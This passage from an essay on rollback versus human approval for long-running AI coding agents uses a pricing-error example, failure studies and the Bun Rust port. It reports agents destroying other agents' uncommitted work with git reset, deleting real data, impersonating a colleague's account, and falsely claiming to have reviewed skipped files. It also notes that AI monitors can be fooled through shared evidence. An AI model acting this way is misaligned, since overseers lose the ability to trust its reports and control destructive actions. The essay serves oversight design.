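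Tests of undo tools can include later work by others without much difficulty. Retro's purpose was to keep what legitimate users had done since a break-in, and Ammann, Jajodia and Liu let new transactions run during the repair. Waghmare and Sufi's small tests of agents already included a second writer.

A benchmark like MettleBench could add a second agent that uses the first one's files, and report the error only after an hour, a day or a week of simulated work. It would need to score separately whether the error is gone and how much of the second agent's correct work still functions. Running the same cases with a forward repair would show at what delay rollback no longer takes less work than repair.

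## What this means for agents that work for days or weeks

Existing tests of undo tools leave out other people's later work. In a long task, the agent also builds on its own earlier steps, so later work can come to depend on an early error even if nobody else touches the project.

### An error at step 40

Suppose the pricing change was one step in a longer task. An agent is moving the company's shop to a new payment service and merges its work as it goes. The task takes 200 steps, at 16 steps a day. The agent changes prices from dollars to cents at step 40, which is day 0 of the earlier example, and finishes the remaining 160 steps on day 10.

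If someone finds the error at the end, up to 160 later steps are in doubt. The number that really depend on step 40 could be much smaller:

- If every step uses the result of the step before it, all 160 depend on the error.
- If every step uses the result of one earlier step picked at random, only 4 do on average.

The second figure comes from a calculation. If k of the first n steps belong to the dependency closure of step 40, the next step joins it with probability k/n, so the closure's average size grows by a factor of (n + 1)/n. Multiplying these factors from step 40 to step 200 gives 200/40 = 5 steps, including step 40. The same calculation gives 20 steps for an error at step 10 and 1.3 for one at step 150, so earlier errors affect more steps on average.

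Real tasks probably fall somewhere in between, but a reviewer can't easily tell which steps used the wrong price. The model has its earlier results in its context when it chooses each new step, so almost any of the 160 steps could have used that price. The reviewer may have to check all of them to find the four that used it.

Errors seem to enter early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, each in its own isolated environment. For each run, an AI model drafted annotations and two people checked them, marking the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point of no recovery, and about step 16 for the first visible sign. The average run in the whole dataset, including successful runs, had about 35 steps,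 so the decisive error typically came about a fifth of the way through.

"Never recovered" means that the agent didn't recover on its own, but a person might have repaired many of these runs after step 12. Zhao and colleagues also used models from 2025, and newer ones may notice their errors sooner.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found much the same pattern in 88 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 200-step task, an error at step 36 would stay hidden for 134 steps. But most of these runs had only a few dozen steps or fewer, so applying the percentages to a task of several days is a guess. The AI model that labelled the runs also had instructions to record the earliest fault that led to the failure, which lowers the 18% figure.

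### Which checks reach an early error

For each of its 95 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also lists the controls that would have both noticed the error and been able to act on it:

| Control | Share of failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% |
| A task description, with limits, that stays fixed from the start | 67% |
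| Checking beliefs against the real system before acting on them | 43% |
| A rule for stopping an agent that is stuck | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Review by a person | 33% |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% |

Checkpoints do so badly because saving a copy doesn't detect errors. Even in the 35 runs where restoring one would have been enough, something else had to find the error first.

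In the shop example, a fixed task description might state that all prices must stay in dollars. A separate judge could compare the agent's new prices with the ones on the company's website. Either would have a reasonable chance of catching step 40 on the day it happened.

These percentages are untested, as are the study's judgements about restoring. The runs also suggest that noticing an error isn't enough to fix it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

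Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, offer one way to schedule checks during a task. A reviewing model looks at the work whenever the agent asks for help, and also after a set number of steps. If it decides that the agent should continue, it gives the situation an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next review:

L = L_min + (1 − ρ) × (L_max − L_min)

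If reviews must be between 5 and 25 steps apart, an urgency of 0.9 leads to another review after 7 steps, and an urgency of 0.1 after 23. If the reviewer finds an error, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points in the researchers' tests.

With reviews at most 25 steps apart, the wrong price would come up for review by step 65, about a day and a half after the change instead of ten days. By then, the colleague had already written the invoice module, on day 1. Yu and colleagues assume that the system can restore the environment to any earlier step, which stops being true once other people are working in it.

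### When several agents share a project

When agents share a project, one agent can also build on another's error. An agent that undoes changes can remove another agent's work.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case of the second problem. Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, and in May 2026 he had many copies of Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. About two minutes into the main translation, one copy ran `git stash`, which sets aside the uncommitted changes in a folder. Another ran `git stash pop`, which brings them back. Then a copy also ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards them. Because the copies shared a folder, these commands affected other copies' unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands, divided the work between four folders with 16 copies in each, and continued the translation.

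*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in the messages between agents. Of the failures that followed, 21% gave no immediate sign. Agents arranged in a chain or a hierarchy succeeded in about 3% of tasks, compared with 53% in a flat arrangement, where correct information could still arrive by another route. In a chain, a wrong price at step 40 would affect every later step.

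### Why a review at the end comes too late

A firm that skips approval might plan to review the finished task and roll back whatever is wrong. That works only if the rollback window is still open for every step. If the agent works at a steady pace for L days and the window lasts w days, then at the end:

share of steps outside the window = 1 − w/L

If the task is shorter than the window, the share is zero. With its invented rates, the race model gave a window of 2.8 or 6 days, depending on whether dependents attract dependents of their own.

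| Length of task | Outside a 6-day window | Outside a 2.8-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 0% |
| 5 days | 0% | 44% |
| 12.5 days (the shop example) | 52% | 78% |
| 30 days | 80% | 91% |

So by the end of the shop task, rolling forward would take less work than rolling back for at least half of the steps, including step 40. The steps that have left the window are the early ones, where errors seem most likely to enter and have the most later work built on them.

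A reviewer who finds an error late also has to work out which step to go back to. Someone who sees a wrong invoice on day 10, for example, does not yet know that the error began at step 40. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which the original error occurred a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and the best automatic method identified the exact step in only 13.2% of cases.

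This is the main argument that rollback can't replace approval for long-horizon agents, which work for hours, days or longer without a person approving each step. It holds only if the task outlasts the rollback window and other people can use the agent's work before the task is finished.

Most agents today don't meet the first condition. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a survey of 306 practitioners, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which found that 68% of agents in commercial use take at most ten steps before a person has to step in. The survey is now fairly old for this field. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

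Agents are capable of more than that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. Anthropic quotes nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. These figures measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Bun's translation, which ran for 11 days, is a better guide to how long agents can keep going, though it used dozens of them and Sumner watched for most of that time.

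### Most actions are easy to reverse

One objection to this argument is that the cases it concerns are rare. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, while 80% of tool calls came from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would slow people down without necessarily improving safety.

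That is a good case against approving everything. But a low rate per action is not a low rate per task. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and they are spread evenly, a 200-step task will include at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.992^200 ≈ 80%

They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so many long programming tasks would contain none and some other tasks would contain dozens. The 0.8% also leaves out actions that become hard to undo later, like the pricing change.

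### The Bun port and cheaper repairs

A stronger reply is that AI makes it easy to roll forward, so it matters less when the rollback window has closed. Bun is the best example so far. It is downloaded more than 22 million times a month, and it had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner wanted to switch to Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. He writes that, until recently, "programming language choice was a one-way decision" for a project like his.

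The translation went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down as a guide.
2. Claude translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning.
4. Up to 64 copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
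5. They then fixed failing tests until the whole test suite passed on every platform.

Sumner merged the result after 11 days. At list prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work. The new version had 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), and his team has since fixed them all. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the project looking successful. But the new code is in use. Willison searched his installed copy of Claude Code, which includes Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

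If AI made rolling forward ten times faster in the earlier example, repairing an error with ten dependents would take 2 hours instead of 20. Even if AI also sped up repairs to the dependents that a revert breaks by the same factor, rolling forward would be faster than reverting once the error had a single dependent. The rollback window would close sooner, but the company would lose much less by missing it.

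However, translating a program is easier than correcting one that others rely on. The new Bun was meant to behave exactly like the old one, so nobody who used it had to change anything. But correcting the pricing function changes what it returns, so every program that reads the price must change too. Willison (2026) considers Bun's test suite, which contained over a million checks, crucial to the project because it was written in a third language and could check the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. But in the shop example, the agent would have written many of the tests after step 40, and those tests would expect cents.

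A faithful translation also keeps old mistakes. The Rust version of Bun inherited an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and a new mistake in the translation allowed real projects to trigger it.

Still, the reply applies well to the company's own programs. Once someone finds the pricing error, an agent could probably adapt the invoice module and the nightly job within an hour. It could also convert the stored totals if the company knows which ones are in cents.

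### What cheaper repairs leave out

Faster programming doesn't speed up negotiations with a client who has already ordered too much stock, and an agent can't recreate records that no longer exist. PocketOS could have rebuilt its software in a day and still not known who had booked which car.

Vendors do have a reason to help with lost records, because customers will pay for agents whose work they can undo. Replit's checkpoints and Railway's longer recovery period after the PocketOS deletion are examples. But this incentive is strongest for damage the customer suffers and can see. Neither the client in the pricing example nor the landlord who rented it a warehouse bought the agent. Buyers also can't easily compare how well two undo tools preserve other people's later work, since the tools' published tests don't measure this.

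If the company has stopped trusting the model itself, using the same model for repairs produces more code that someone has to check. Bun's translation added just over a million lines, far more than one person could read closely. Sumner read a good deal of it, but he relied mainly on the tests and on checking that the reviewing copies of Claude were reviewing the code properly.

Having a second copy of the model review the work adds less protection than it appears to. Suppose a writer and a reviewer, each working alone, would overlook 20% of the writer's errors. If they overlooked errors independently, only 4% would get past both. But if the reviewer overlooks 80% of the errors that the writer overlooked, 16% get past both. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling them used a source of evidence that the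 monitors shared. In the shop example, a reviewer that reads the agent's own note that "prices are in cents" will probably approve the invoice module, however many copies of the reviewer the company runs.

Agents can also misreport their checking. In another study cited there, coding agents in 68% of runs skipped files they were supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the skipped files. A company that distrusts a model needs a way to check the repairs that doesn't depend on that model, such as older tests, a different model with access to other evidence, or people who know the code.

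### Where to put the review

If a person can't check everything an agent does, the company has to decide when checking is most useful. The person could approve every action in advance, review the finished task, or review work just before others can start to rely on it.

Suppose the reviewer has two hours in total for the shop task, and the agent needs to release work to others five times, by merging code, changing shared data or sending something outside the company.

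| | Before every action | At the end | Before others can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 200 | 1 | 5 |
| Time for each | 36 seconds | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| When the reviewer sees the pricing change | Day 0, before the edit | Day 10 | Day 0, before the merge |
| What a correction involves | A different edit | New code, converted totals and a letter to the client | A new edit on the agent's branch |

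Having a person approve every action gives the earliest warning. But the pricing change is the fortieth request of its kind, it looks harmless, and the reviewer has 36 seconds. Most of the testers in Anthropic's exercise approved a plainly dangerous command, so few reviewers would be likely to question a multiplication by 100. The agent also has to wait whenever nobody is there to answer, so overnight it would stop after a single step.

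A reviewer at the end has plenty of time and can see the whole result, so they would probably notice invoices in the wrong unit. But by then the client has already acted on the report.

The third option puts the review at the point where mistakes become harder to undo. Until then, only the agent's own later steps depend on them, and going back to a checkpoint discards those steps without harming anyone else's work. The agent can keep working on its branch while it waits for an answer. If the reviewer rejects the pricing change, the agent goes back to step 39 and continues with dollars. If an answer takes half a day, the agent loses at most eight steps to a rejection.

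These points are usually far fewer than the agent's steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who saw just those two could have stopped the run almost at once.

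Sumner made a similar distinction for Bun. He merged the Rust version on 14 May, when he was confident enough to commit to it but not to release it. More checks followed, including 11 rounds of security review. Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, and in July the public could still get it only as a test version. Each time a new group of users began to depend on it, it had passed more checks than the previous group had required.

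A review before release can still miss the error. On day 0 no invoice module exists, so a list of programs affected by the pricing change would be empty. The reviewer has to know that prices should be in dollars, or find that in a fixed task description. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. If the agent also prepares the client's report, the company gets a second chance to catch the error on day 4, when sales figures a hundred times too high should be easier to spot than one line of code. By then the invoice module needs repair, but no outsider has acted yet.

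The approval must also apply to one exact version. Otherwise, the agent could add a commit after the review, and the company would release a version that nobody has checked.

The hardest part is knowing when others can start to rely on the work. Merging and emailing are easy to recognise, but a colleague might copy code from an unfinished branch, or a nightly job might read a table that the agent regards as a draft. The company therefore has to control who can read the agent's work as well as what the agent can change.

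Some actions also do damage without producing anything that others rely on. Deleting PocketOS's storage volume released no new work, so a rule that covered only releases would have allowed it. The company also needs a review before an agent destroys what may be the only copy of something. PocketOS's agent was working on a test version when it deleted the real data, so it might not have recognised that this rule applied, and the storage service would have had to enforce it.
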